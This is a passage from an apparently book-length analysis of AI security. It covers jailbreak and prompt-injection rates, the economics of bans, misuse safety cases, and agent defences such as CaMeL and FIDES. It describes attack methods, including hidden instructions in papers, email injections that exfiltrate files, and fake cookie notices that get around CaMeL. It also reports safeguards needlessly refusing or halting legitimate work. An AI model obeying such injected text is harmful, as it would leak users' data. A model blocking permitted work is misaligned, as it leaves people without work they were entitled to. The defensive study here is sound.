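A single case can prove that a breach is possible and show how it leads to harm, but not how often breaches happen. Researchers publish the attack that worked and seldom mention the ones they abandoned, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. Companies may keep quiet about breaches, and a victim whose agent forwards a document may never notice, which can make attacks look rarer than they are. Rehberger's 10 successes in 15 runs measure how often his attack works once a user sends Claude to a site like his, but nobody knows how often users do that.

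Failed attacks sometimes become known by chance. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows online discussions among Claude users, reported in August that Claude Code had recognised and refused an injection served by a well-known website. The report confirms that injections are present on ordinary websites, but if the agent had obeyed this one, its user might not have noticed anything to report.

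Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures come from live use, but they aren't attack rates, because they include the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong data. They also cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. People may choose auto mode for different kinds of work, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

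Counts of blocked actions have a similar problem. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included an action that auto mode blocked. Some of those blocks may have stopped attacks, but others will have stopped mistakes or harmless commands, and an attack that got through would not be counted.

Anyone can search public documents for hidden instructions without access to a company's private records. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in 17 research papers posted online, from 14 institutions in eight countries. Like the job applicant's hidden line in David C's example, the text was meant for an AI reader, and it asked for a favourable review. This showed that people were already using injections for their own advantage outside security research. But Nikkei could count only the papers in which it recognised hidden instructions, and it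 could not tell how many reviewers had given those papers to a model or how many of those models had followed the instructions.

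## Reducing the number and the value of attempts

Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know their target, and that every retry gives the operator another chance to notice them. If that is right, a defence that sometimes fails can still make attacks slow, expensive or unprofitable. How much this helps depends on how often operators detect failed attempts and what attackers lose when they are caught.

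### Success before a ban

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the operator detects it with probability d and bans the account. Each attempt then ends in success, with probability p, in a ban, with probability (1 − p)d, or in a failure that nobody notices. After an unnoticed failure the attacker simply tries again, so only the first two outcomes settle the matter. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

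p / (p + (1 − p)d) = p / (p + d − pd).

If p is 0.2% and d is 5%, this comes to about 3.9%. Without bans, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 33% chance of success. An attacker who opens a new account after every ban needs about 26 accounts on average to succeed, each lasting about 19 attempts.

Using 26 accounts for 19 attempts each gives roughly 500 attempts, which is also the average number needed without any bans (1/p). Bans add the price of the lost accounts but don't make any single attempt less likely to work. That price is about $50 if an account costs $2, and more than $5,000 if each one requires a $200 stolen identity. An attacker who wants money should give up if the prize is worth less than the lost accounts, but someone with a political motive might carry on.

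When p is much smaller than d, the chance of success is close to p/d, so doubling the detection rate d helps about as much as halving the success rate p. A company that struggles to make its model more robust can get a similar benefit from better monitoring, at least against attackers who need accounts.

Monitoring also flags legitimate users. Anthropic's second generation of constitutional classifiers refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If every refusal led to a ban, and refusals were spread evenly across users, 39% of people who sent 1,000 messages would lose their accounts. Banning users only at the third detection would cut that to 1.4%, but it would raise an attacker's chance of success per account from 3.9% to 11%. In practice, false alarms fall mostly on people such as biologists and security engineers, whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

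### Cheap accounts, rehearsal and open weights

The calculation assumes that the attacker has to search on the live system and that a new account costs something. If accounts are nearly free, needing 26 is no obstacle. An attacker can also spread attempts across many accounts so that none looks suspicious. If that reduced d from 5% to 1%, the average number of accounts needed would fall from 26 to 6. Attackers also keep what they learned after a ban, so p may be higher on the tenth account than on the first.

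OpenAI takes this into account in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra, which covers repeated attempts and the hijacked accounts of trusted users. It also covers harmful projects that people split into permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, like the mosaic prompts described earlier. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk of a whole campaign, which requires monitoring that can connect separate conversations.

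Rehearsal undermines this calculation more. GPT-Red practised its vending machine attack on a simulation, so its failed practice attempts never reached the live system. If rehearsal raised the chance of success on each live attempt to 20%, the attacker would succeed before a ban 83% of the time, with d still at 5%.

Most outsiders lack such a close copy of their target, but they can practise on other models. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems. But in the Gray Swan competition, injections that had succeeded against a weak Qwen model never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

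With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the operator and the attacker can be the same person. Then nobody detects the failures, so d is zero and the formula gives certain success for any p above zero. The attacker may not even need a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, that users can switch off separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch copies it no longer hosts.

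### One target or a million

Bans also matter less to a prompt injection attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. Suppose an injection has a 0.05% chance of working each time an agent reads it. An attacker who wants one particular executive's files would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of success, and the executive might notice them. But an attacker who will accept any victim can plant the text once on a popular web page, and if a million agents read the page, the injection will hijack about 500 of them.

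A user who visits the page therefore faces a reassuringly low risk of 1 in 2,000, but the same rate is alarming for the company whose customers own those million agents. The figure of 500 is an average over many possible injections. Agents that run the same model on the same text tend to respond the same way, so one page might hijack none of them and another might hijack 50,000.

A large number of readers gives the defender an advantage too, because one detection can protect everyone who comes later. Suppose the agents read the page one after another, the company detects 5% of the failures, and it blocks the page for all its customers at the first detection. The first detection would come after about 20 readings, and the expected number of hijacked agents would be only

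p / ((1 − p)d) ≈ 0.01.

If the block took an hour and 10,000 agents read the page in that time, the expected number would rise to about five. Reaction time would then matter far more than the detection rate.

This protection works only if the agents report to a company that can act on the alarm. It is also weaker against an attacker who plants hundreds of differently worded pages. It does little for the executive, because no other agent reads the emails first.

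### A safety case built on effort

Most jailbreakers need repeated access to an operator's system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate harm from the effort needed to get past safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant adds less than an agreed amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

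The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of requests that a novice would need help with, and hired testers try to get the protected model to answer them usefully. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests were answered after a given number of hours. Partly useful answers get partial credit, based on how they compare with an unprotected model's answers.

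Bans would keep interrupting these tests, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. The software notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods, such as identity theft, that the team can't try.

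Safeguards can also delay attackers who have limited patience. If a novice makes Q requests a day, a project that needs r answers takes r/Q days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds E(r) days in total, the project takes r/Q + E(r) days. For example, 60 answers at two a day would take 30 days, and an extra day of effort for each answer would stretch that to 90.

The developer combines this delay with an estimate of how long attackers persist:

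expected harm per year = number of projects per year × average chance of success × damage per success.

This is the expected-loss formula again, averaged over attackers who give up at different times. In the following invented example, 100 people start a project each year, and the safeguards triple the time needed.

| Time before giving up | People per year | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected AI | With safeguards |
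|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 year | 10 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.5** | **3.1** | **0.9** |

The unprotected model adds 2.6 successes a year to the 0.5 that would have happened anyway, and the protected model adds 0.4. The safeguards stop everyone who gives up within a month. More than half of the remaining successes come from the ten most persistent people.

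The developer doesn't release the model if the estimated risk is above the agreed limit. After release, testers keep looking for weaknesses and search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, since many more people are now trying to find them. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on the black market if the price drops to what a novice might pay. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

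Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rose quickly, but it didn't pass the limit for three months because novices' projects could take months. With those settings, responding within a month was soon enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes days, and they leave that problem open.

The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. It assumes too that attackers make the same requests in the same order whatever the safeguards do, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long a project takes. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It may be most useful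 for identifying which quantities a developer has to measure, since a jailbreak success rate alone doesn't show how long attackers persist or how much harm they could do.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has some of the best evidence on how much effort attacks take. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but some took much longer than others. With two leading systems released six months apart, an expert got past one system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the other.

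Progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the Institute's Xander Davies, reports that jailbreaking the latest models takes from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. For requests outside the areas companies focus on, it can take only about 10 minutes. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

Results from 2026 don't show the time continuing to rise. Digital Today reports that the Institute's testers took about six hours to find a method that bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and produced dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, says testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working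 through long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. OpenAI blocked the specific methods, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These results don't show that safeguards have become weaker, because the earlier seven-hour figure concerned biology.

The Institute's testers also have advantages that criminals lack. OpenAI has given them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of the usual protections, and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. It has also switched off some defences and enforcement to let them test individual parts. An outsider would probably need longer, and the Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert.

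Even so, seven hours is very little compared with a project that takes months. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, safeguards work well if every answer takes extra effort, but a universal jailbreak takes effort to find once and then works on many questions. Anyone who copies one from a website skips even that effort. A seven-hour delay therefore offers little protection unless bans and repairs keep forcing attackers to start again.

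Other testers have had less success against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using a method that probably wouldn't work on other tasks. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task. The testers, tasks and access differed from the Institute's, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results is due to the model.

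Costs in money are equally hard to compare. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least $14,000. This estimate applies to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software to try random combinations of known methods. The Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, so a skilled person who adapts their attempts may pay much less. A novice as defined in the safety case might also be able to afford $14,000.

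Timm and colleagues warn that people whom one model refuses can try another, so the cost that matters is the lowest cost of jailbreaking any model that can help them. If Grok 4.5, at $58 per universal jailbreak, is good enough for an attacker's purpose, better safeguards on Claude won't prevent the harm.

They could still delay it if only the most capable models can help. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. At the end of 2025, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Defenders could use those months to repair vulnerable software, for example, but they would have to finish before capable models without safeguards became available.

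### Repairing the defences quickly

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it soon stops working. In OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons, an attacker would need repeated help with problems at many stages, and one dangerous answer would usually not be enough. If a project needs help for 60 days and the company blocks each jailbreak after three days, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks. If each takes seven hours of expert work to find, the attacker needs 140 hours instead of the seven that a single lasting jailbreak would take.

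In the example safety case, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. OpenAI described a similar cycle for prompt injection in December 2025. It trains its browser agent on newly found attacks and uses records of them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It can also copy techniques it sees real attackers use, test its products against them, and change the defences for everyone.

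Two things can make these repairs less effective than the calculation suggests. A company can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for longer than one who posts it online. The next jailbreak may also be a small variation on the last, and so take less time to find. If each new one took half an hour instead of seven hours, 20 of them would take ten hours. A repair that blocks one wording is therefore much less useful than one that blocks the underlying method.

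Limits on the number of requests give the company more time to repair its defences. At 20 attempts a day, the 500 attempts in the earlier example would take 25 days, during which the company might change them several times. But an attacker with 25 accounts could make all 500 attempts in a day, so a limit on each account works only if accounts are hard to get.

### Identity checks and vetted access

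Identity checks make accounts harder to get. In the example safety case, users have to prove who they are through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, so someone who has been banned can't easily open another account. Someone who keeps making suspicious requests is temporarily suspended, then warned and finally banned. In the worst cases, a staff member reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

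OpenAI used stronger versions of several of these measures for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a persistent attacker could still get past these refusals, OpenAI added stricter refusals and wider monitoring for accounts it considers risky, and set up a team to respond to newly found jailbreaks at any hour.

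OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and repairing software flaws. Vetting lets a company help professionals with work that it refuses to do for unvetted users, but it also makes professionals' accounts more valuable to steal.

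Much of this protection also hinders honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that a company runs through its own software stops. In OpenAI's biology tests, unsafe responses to the most serious requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while needless refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

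More precise rules can block less legitimate work. Anthropic lets any user have Claude Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in finished programs whose source code isn't available, because attackers make such searches more often than defenders do. This also blocks researchers who have a good reason to examine such a program, unless Anthropic has approved them for wider access.

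Governments can also influence who gets access. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 and was working with the US government on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Restricting a release reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also excludes most honest users, including defenders at small organisations that may struggle to pass vetting.

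## Designing agents so that a successful attack does little harm

Vetting users does little against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. Designers can still limit what a hijacked agent is able to do.

Suppose Maya has an assistant that reads her email, searches her files and sends messages for her. She asks it to summarise the week's emails about a building project and send the summary to her colleague Tom. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains hidden instructions to find the company's salary file and send it to an outside address. In the simplest design, one model reads everything, chooses every action and has access to every tool, so if it follows the hidden instructions, the attacker gets the salary file.

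In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw, but David C doubts that they can fix it in a language model. He advises designers to assume that anyone who can mislead the model has direct access to its tools, and to limit the model's actions with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is still too high, he writes, the job may not suit a language model.

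### Taking away permissions

The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access its job requires. Maya's assistant needs to read her project emails, but not to delete them or open the salary folder. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent never have more permissions than its user, and that it have as few as its work allows. The paper applies the same principle to tools. A standard command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds, so the paper recommends giving the agent a version that only searches.

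A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files and network connections its operator has allowed. A sandbox containing no passwords would probably have limited the damage from an attack like Rehberger's on Claude Code, because the malicious code would have had none to steal.

Permissions are too coarse to prevent every misuse, though. Maya's assistant has to send messages, so its sandbox must let them out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can then make an agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. Even without access to the salary folder, a hijacked assistant could forward her whole inbox and all the project files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

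David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails Maya can't search her files, so her assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading the stranger's email. A hijacked assistant could then do only what the stranger could have done anyway. But applied literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from doing the job Maya gave it, which was to write to Tom in her name, once it had read the stranger's email.

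### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Maya's assistant meets all three. Her inbox alone accounts for the first two, since it is private and anyone can write to it.

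The third condition is easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a web address, or show the user a link to click, can leak data because the address itself can contain the stolen text. When researchers have reported such flaws, companies have usually fixed them by blocking the channel that leaked the data. They can't do this for people who build their own agents by connecting tools from different sources. One such tool, for the programming site GitHub, met all three conditions by itself. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

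Willison's conditions cover theft, but an attacker who wants to delete Maya's files doesn't need a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the third condition to include changing things as well as communicating. Under the rule, an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in a single session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a job needs all three, it should have human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta suggests three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant, but each leaves some attacks possible.

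| What the assistant gives up | Meta's suggestion | What a hijacked assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read email only from trusted senders | Anything, if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | Run in a test environment without sensitive data | Send spam, if it can reach real people |
| Free communication | Send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Give Maya a false summary, or mislead a trusted recipient |

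An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A developer can apply this simple rule in a few minutes, but it is coarse. Maya's request needs all three properties, so she would have to approve the message to Tom even in weeks without an attack.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

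Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current language models. They propose six patterns for more limited agents. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies the patterns to Maya's assistant.

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What an attacker's email could still do |
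|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise email either |
| Plan, then execute | Commits to a list of actions before it reads any email | Change what the message to Tom says |
| Map-reduce | Gives each email to a separate model, which may only answer yes or no | Get itself wrongly included or left out |
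| Dual model | Plans with one model that never sees the emails, and reads them with another that has no tools | Falsify whatever the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | Writes a program for the task, then runs it on the emails | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Deletes the user's request before it writes the answer | Influence the answer, since this pattern guards against malicious requests |

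Planning first protects the salary file in our example. The assistant commits to reading the project emails and sending one message to Tom, and the hidden text can't add a file search to that plan. But the hidden text can still change the message, perhaps to ask Tom to approve a payment.

The attacker gains more if the plan already includes a search. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. If the sender is the attacker, hidden text in the email can make the assistant search for something more sensitive and encode it in the reply as invisible characters, without departing from the plan to search and reply.

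### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds labels and checks to the dual-model pattern. Separating the models isn't enough. For example, Maya might ask the assistant to find Tom's new address in this week's emails and send him the project budget. The model that reads the emails has no tools, so it can't send anything itself. But hidden text in an email could make it return the attacker's address instead of Tom's, and the assistant would then send the budget to the attacker.

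Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL deals with this. Its planning model would write a short program, roughly like this:

```
emails  = read_emails("this week")
address = ask_reader("What is Tom's new address?", emails)
budget  = find_file("project budget")
send_message(address, budget)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planning model sees Maya's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of her emails or files. It writes the whole program before anything else happens.
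2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails and attaches labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for Tom's address. If hidden text tells this model to send the salary file, it can't, and it can't pass the instruction on because the planning model never sees its answer.
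4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable with the emails' labels. It therefore treats the address as untrusted, even if it is correct.
5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the data and the labels and either allows the action or blocks it. A sensible policy here would let the budget go only to people who already have permission to read it. Tom has permission and the attacker doesn't.

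*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add an action the program doesn't contain. This is immunity, in the sense defined earlier, to attempts to add an action. The threat model assumes that Maya, the planning model and the tools can be trusted. Unlike the proofs about models themselves, the argument holds even if the quarantined model follows every injection it reads.

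A hijacked quarantined model can still return false information. If Maya asks for a summary of her emails, the model can write a false one, and the program will send it to Tom.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without any attacks. It completed 49. In another 22, the program the model wrote didn't do what the user had asked, and a better planning model might fix these failures. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the remaining 26.

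### FIDES and its results

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses labels and a quarantined model but chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the model opens the variable, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies block many of its later actions.

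When data from several sources is combined, its label keeps the restrictions of every source. If Maya, Tom and Ana may read an email, and Maya, Tom and Lee may read a file, then only Maya and Tom may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted if either source is. FIDES checks two main policies. One allows a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced it, and the other allows data to go only to people who may read it.

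FIDES can also reveal a small part of what it has hidden. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to create a calendar entry if anyone has requested a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no, which it can get from the quarantined model without reading the emails. That answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, but an attacker could still cause a false yes and add an unwanted meeting to Maya's calendar.

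Costa and colleagues attacked FIDES on AgentDojo with a fixed injection that names the tools it wants the agent to use. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the policies on, but the researchers excluded them for reasons such as the policies permitting the action or the attack changing only some text. The zero therefore covers only actions that break the policies, not whether every message was accurate.

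The next table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks. The bottom row weights each group by its number of tasks.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (40) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel (20) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking (16) | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages (21) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
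| **All 97** | **81.9%** | **40.8%** | **51.7%** |

So security lowered the completion rate by about 30 percentage points. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, an old model that often mixed up the variables. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. But part of the loss was deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

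### Several agents, or a whole screen

CaMeL and FIDES assume one agent with a fixed set of tools, and researchers in 2026 tried to extend them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a coordinator instructed the other two. They asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the applicants. An injection in the database made the system email the data to an outsider as well.

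The attack worked because the coordinator put the summary, including the injection, into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so its planning model read the injection and added the extra email to its program. Each agent followed its own program correctly, but the summary lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the other. The researchers proposed sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. In their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. The agents completed fewer tasks with the new method, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

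Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for whatever might appear. The resulting programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

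Foerster and colleagues also found a way around the protection. A program for browsing the web will usually include a step that closes any cookie notice. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and when the agent clicks on it, the browser opens the attacker's site, even though the attacker has added no new action to the program. Policies are little help because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but such defences only make these attacks less likely to work.

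CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, improves on CaMeL's policies by checking the complete program before it runs. CaMeL checks each action as it comes up, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as requiring someone to approve a message before the assistant sends it. CaMeLoT looks for any path through the program that would break such a rule. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL wasn't built to express, so the result doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

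### Asking the user

Most products have less rigid defences than CaMeL and fall back on asking the user. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it doesn't rely on filtering what its agents read because the best injections now resemble the messages that fraudsters write to people, and recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie. One 2025 example was an email about a company restructuring, which casually mentioned that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests.

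OpenAI therefore also looks at the two things an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Following a link is a typical sink. Safe Url tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way. OpenAI writes that the model refuses most attacks of this kind before Safe Url is needed.

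With this protection, Maya's hijacked assistant could send the salary file only if Safe Url missed the transmission or Maya approved it, which she might well do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve unsafe actions, and that even careful users can't see data hidden in invisible characters. A draft is also much harder to check when the assistant reads it aloud than when it appears on a screen. The approval figures for Claude Code reported earlier suggest that failures of user approval are common.

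Asking users fewer and better questions should help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planning model information about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. If Maya receives a harmless email with ten jobs for the assistant, she can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. But if she vouches for a malicious email, the assistant will treat the attacker's instructions as hers.

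### Where the guarantees end

The policies control actions, so an attacker who can achieve their aim through an allowed action doesn't have to break any policy. Maya's assistant is allowed to write to Tom, and a false summary could lead him to pay a fake invoice. Every check would pass, since Maya asked for the message and Tom is allowed to read it. A policy could require the message's content to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't summarise email from strangers.

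The guarantees also depend on the labels and policies, which somebody has to write correctly. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's only readers were its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely. A company might relabel a document as trusted after a filter finds no injection in it, and the guarantee would then depend on the filter. Some systems have a language model do part of this work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of adaptive attacks on such defences, describes a defence called Progent, in which a model derives the policies from the user's request and updates them as the agent works. If an attacker can influence those updates, ordinary software will enforce the wrong policy.

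FIDES blocks direct flows of private data, but an observer who sees which actions the agent takes can still infer small amounts of private information. If the assistant writes to a recruiter only when Maya's files contain a resignation letter, any message to the recruiter reveals that the letter exists. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this, because doing so would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read something private.

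### Does safety cost too much?

Critics can fairly object that these designs remove much of what makes an agent useful. People want an assistant to handle a whole inbox, which requires acting on what other people have written. If a secure assistant can't do this, people may choose a less secure one that can. The AgentDojo results support the objection, since the ordinary agent completed 82% of the tasks and FIDES completed 52%.

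Kolluri and colleagues reply that this comparison is unfair because it gives the ordinary agent credit for finishing tasks with nobody checking its actions, when a cautious company would make it ask before doing anything consequential. They counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the secure designs finished more of them, with FIDES at 50% and Prudentia at 59%, compared with 24% for the ordinary agent. When the agents could ask, the ordinary agent needed 48 approvals from the user across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 19.

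The reply is convincing for companies that would insist on approvals, but weaker for a product that already works without most of them, such as Claude Code in auto mode. Users would notice the tasks that a stricter design left unfinished and might never notice the attacks it prevented.

How much usefulness an agent loses to these defences also depends heavily on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on what strangers write. AgentDojo's tasks fit this expectation. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the office tasks, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. In a test where web agents only had to comment on a post or vote for it, Prudentia stopped every attack and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent,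 which injections often distracted. Better models should reduce the losses caused by poor planning, but they won't recover the tasks that require an agent to obey an untrusted document, because attacks exploit the same behaviour that those tasks need.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to contain

All these designs treat the user's request as trusted. CaMeL's planning model writes its program from that request, and FIDES labels it as trusted. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the malicious text is in the trusted request itself. Kolluri and colleagues state that jailbreaks are outside their threat model.

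Hijacking and jailbreaks also do harm in different ways. A hijacked assistant needs tools to hurt Maya, and software can check, limit or refuse each tool call. In a jailbreak, the answer itself may be harmful, and a sandbox doesn't help because the model is useful only if the operator lets its answers out.

Designers can contain a jailbreak by restricting the answers a system can give. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medicines chatbot that shows only passages from the official leaflet. A user might trick it into leaving out an important warning, but could not make it show anything that isn't in the leaflet. A homework tutor that could only choose comments from a fixed list would be unable to write a pupil's essay, whatever the pupil typed, but it would also be unable to explain anything the comments don't cover. A general chatbot has to be able to write almost anything, so its developer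 still depends on the model and its filters to recognise the answers it shouldn't give.
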